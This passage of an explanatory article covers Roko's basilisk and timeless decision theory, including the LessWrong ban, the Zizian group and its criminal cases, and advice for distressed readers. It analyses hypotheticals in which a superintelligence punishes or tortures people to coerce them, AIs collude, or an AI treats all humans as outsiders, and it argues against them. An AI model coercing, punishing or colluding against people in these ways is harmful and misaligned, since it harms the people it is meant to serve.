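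*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) gives a more precise way to ask which norms would be shared. Two people who must meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to make the obvious choice. The essay applies the same idea to a vast and varied population of hypothetical civilisations. Each must call an act "good" or "bad", and tries to give the answer that most of the others will give. They would call stealing "bad" if they all recognised that as the more obvious answer. The essay presents this as a prediction about what they would say, not a proof that stealing is wrong.

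The result depends on how the question is worded. A reader of the essay objected that civilisations might more naturally agree on two norms, that stealing from one's own group is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. The finder could then return a neighbour's wallet and keep a foreigner's without breaking either norm. A superintelligence that followed the same norms might regard all humans as outsiders.

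In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) is also more cautious than Critch about how far such norms would match our own. He suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of powerful beings elsewhere, and that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that follows them. But he warns that it could be unwise to insist that human norms prevail at any cost, which implies that the two might differ. If they agree, acausal reasoning gives the finder another reason to do what she already had reason to do, but otherwise she has no way of knowing what those beings want her to do with the wallet.

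## People who took the argument literally

Most people who hear of the argument treat it as a puzzle or a joke, but it has badly frightened a few. A small group in California adopted its own version of timeless decision theory as a guide to life. Authorities have linked the group to six deaths, and observers disagree about how much its ideas contributed to the deaths.

### The ban on LessWrong

Yudkowsky reacted angrily to Roko's post in July 2010. He called Roko an "idiot", deleted the post and banned discussion of the topic on LessWrong for five years. Roko had mentioned that the idea was giving someone nightmares, and Yudkowsky didn't want other readers to suffer too. He also worried that some variant of the argument might work even though this one didn't. Such a variant would be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that can cause harm when it spreads. In 2014 he explained that he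 had never believed Roko's argument, but that it had seemed close to a large class of potentially harmful ideas that could benefit nobody. He said he was shocked that someone who thought he had found such an idea would publish it.

Roko's decision to publish is puzzling for the same reason. If the superintelligence would punish only people who knew about it, telling people about it put them in danger. One LessWrong reader suggested that Roko may not have taken his own argument very seriously. Another thought he wanted allies who would help prevent anyone from creating such an AI. The second explanation fits better with Bensinger's account, in which Roko was arguing against building such an AI.

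The ban made the post famous. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and many outsiders assumed that LessWrong's users believed it. Bensinger tried to correct this in 2015 by pointing out that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that users could post on the site without anyone else's endorsement. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure how it affected people they had never met.

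The ban also does not show that Yudkowsky believed the argument. Someone who thinks an idea has a small chance of hurting people and no chance of helping them has a reason to delete it. But that reason is much weaker if deleting the idea draws far more people's attention to it, as happened here.

The idea later spread as a joke. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and she and Elon Musk began a relationship after he made the same pun in 2018. According to publicity for one of her later songs, listening to it would make future AI overlords less likely to delete the listener's offspring. This wouldn't require an acausal link, since streaming services keep records of what people play. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the basilisk more seriously, as an example of "implicit religion", in which people's commitments take a religious form.

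### Ziz LaSota's version of timeless choice

Ziz LaSota is a blogger who studied computer engineering and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the "rationalists", the community around LessWrong. Much of her writing concerns "timeless decisions", according to the magazine New Humanist. She and her associates became known for living by ideas that most rationalists treated as thought experiments. Outsiders call them "Zizians", a name they don't use themselves. There were never more than about a dozen of them, and they don't regard themselves as having a clear leader.

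LaSota reportedly believes that each decision expresses a single choice made across all times. TDT gives this view limited support. If a person faces the same dispute this year and next, and reasons about it in the same way, the two choices are linked. But giving way to a friend today doesn't entail giving way to a robber in ten years, because the situations differ and the reasoning may too. LaSota's view also assumes that a fixed character determines all of a person's choices, so that any one of them reveals the rest. That psychological claim is hard to reconcile with how much people's choices vary with sleep and mood.

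Even if the premise were true, it wouldn't show that people should fight harder over small things. Suppose someone will face 1,000 disputes over $20, and fighting any one of them costs $100. If today's choice settles all the others, giving in costs $20,000 and fighting costs $100,000, not just the $100 for today's dispute. Fighting is cheaper only if more than 800 of the disputes never happen because other people expect a fight.

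LaSota's circle also believed that TDT required them to firmly oppose blackmail and other things they considered wrong. This contributed to a bitter break with MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, over what they saw as the organizations' ethical failings. TDT supports refusing a threat only when the threatener predicts well enough. A rule of *always* refusing therefore assumes that every threatener predicts that well, or that no punishment is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of refusing.

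Such a rule also depends on recognising threats correctly. A creditor who sues over an unpaid debt may want the money whether or not the debtor is the kind of person who gives in to pressure, so refusing to pay won't prevent the lawsuit. Refusing a threat means only declining to do what the threatener demands. The argument for refusing doesn't justify violence against the threatener, which is a separate act with its own consequences. People who resolve to fight anyone they consider a bully are in much the same position as Kokotajlo's two AIs, which went to war because they defined bullying differently.

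Some of LaSota's statements suggest that she considers eating meat akin to murder. New Humanist reports that she expects any superintelligence to agree, and to punish people who ate meat. TDT implies none of this, because it doesn't specify what an agent should value. Her conclusion depends on the moral premise that eating meat is a very serious wrong, which many vegans accept, and on the premise that any superintelligence would share this view. But a superintelligence that only wanted to make paperclips presumably wouldn't care whether people had eaten meat.

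The superintelligence would then need a reason to punish people for meals they had already eaten. If its purpose was deterrence, it would face the same obstacle as Roko's superintelligence, since people today can't tell whether it would carry out the punishment. If it valued punishing wrongdoers for its own sake, it wouldn't need to deter anyone. But then TDT would be unnecessary, because the superintelligence could learn from shopping records what people had bought, so even a CDT agent would have a reason to avoid meat.

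LaSota also feared for herself. In a blog passage that The New York Times quoted in 2025, she wrote that she had come to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she persisted in trying to save the world. This reverses Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punished people for doing too little to help. Her version assumes that AIs with different goals would cooperate to punish one person and would gain something by it. It also fits badly with her circle's rule about threats. If she would always refuse to give in, AIs that could predict this would have nothing to gain by threatening her.

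### The deaths and the criminal cases

Curtis Lind, the landlord of some of the group's members in Vallejo, California, said that several people stabbed him in November 2022. He shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. On 31 December 2022, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was due to testify about the attack when he was killed on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland and group member Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont.

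Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carries up to 15 years in prison (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She will represent herself in that case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). The charge followed her arrest in Maryland in February 2025 with Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, and all three also faced state charges, including trespassing and gun and drug offences. Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article hostile to the group, reports that LaSota's state case came to a halt in August 2026 and that Blank is free on bond.

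In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. They said she did not act alone and may not have fired the shots herself. Zajko denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). She also faces a federal charge in Vermont of lying on her application to buy the gun that authorities say killed Maland.

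Teresa Youngblut, who was in the car with Bauckholt, has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland, and federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) describes a July filing in which her lawyer questioned whether law enforcement accounts of the shooting were accurate. The first hearing in more than a year took place on 28 September 2026 (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

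Two people face murder charges in California over Borhanian's death, on the theory that their alleged attack on Lind led him to shoot her in self-defence. Their trial is due to start in January 2027. Another associate of the group is charged with murdering Lind, according to the Associated Press article *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026).

### Disagreement about the causes

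Some observers blame the group's way of thinking. Read (2025) argued in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* that rationalists work through elaborate thought experiments and then try to live by the conclusions, however ridiculous they seem. He thought this had made the movement prone to producing cult-like groups, but he didn't think it necessarily leads to violence. He also mentioned LaSota's charisma and skill with words. Anna Salamon, the director of CFAR, was more concerned about the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She thought anyone who believes this is already partway to a doomsday cult.

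Io Dodds, a transgender journalist close to the rationalist movement, told New Humanist that the group's dynamics were an important part of the story. Most of the members are transgender and felt somewhat excluded from the mainstream movement, and their strict veganism set them further apart. They couldn't afford housing in the Bay Area, so they lived close together on boats and later in trucks. They also reportedly practised sleep deprivation. Dodds remembered being drawn deeper into rationalist ideas herself and feeling that the world was at stake. The feeling faded as she found other things to ground her.

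These explanations are compatible. Dodds described a "little alarm" that most people feel when seemingly logical steps lead to a morally unacceptable conclusion. A person can learn to ignore that alarm by treating it as a bias, and is more likely to do so when everyone around them ignores it too. Isolation would then make the ideas more dangerous by removing the friends and relatives who might object.

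The allegations also include more ordinary motives that don't depend on a theory of rational choice. Lind had sued the group for unpaid rent, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying. Some defendants reject the official account altogether. In court filings quoted in The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, Zajko accused the authorities of murdering Bauckholt and framing Youngblut.

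Many people have read about TDT without hurting anyone, so the theory alone can't explain the violence. It might still have contributed in this group, because a belief that one must never give way could make a quarrel over rent turn violent. But nobody has shown that this happened, and LaSota's blog can't show what someone else was thinking during an attack. Evidence about the defendants' motives may emerge at their trials.

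### People frightened by the basilisk

There is no reliable estimate of how many people the basilisk has seriously distressed. The evidence is a few reports, beginning with the nightmares Roko mentioned. Roko later wished that he "had never learned about any of these ideas". RationalWiki's editors said they wrote their article on the basilisk after distressed LessWrong readers emailed them for help. These reports suggest that some people were seriously distressed, but Gwern's remark and the lack of other cases suggest that the number is small. Some frightened people may have kept quiet, though, especially while the ban was in force.

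The ban made it harder to help people who took the argument literally. Yudkowsky wanted to protect readers, but when he deleted the post he also removed comments that explained what was wrong with the argument. Anyone who had already heard of the basilisk could no longer discuss it on LessWrong, where people understood it best.

RationalWiki's article advises worried readers that others have had the same fear and calmed down, and that the argument depends on a long chain of doubtful assumptions. It also repeats a comparison by the science fiction writer Charles Stross. If a superintelligence develops by repeatedly improving itself, people alive today will have contributed to it only very indirectly. Punishing them for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what her descendants would do.

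Pointing out how unlikely the punishment is may not reassure someone who imagines it lasting almost forever, since a long enough punishment can outweigh any small probability. Yudkowsky's objection, that a superintelligence would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, may help more because it doesn't depend on the size of the punishment.

Some people stay frightened even after they see that the argument fails. For them, RationalWiki's article recommends spending time with people outside the rationalist community and talking about other things. It also suggests seeing a therapist, since even one who has never heard of the basilisk will probably have had patients with similar fears.
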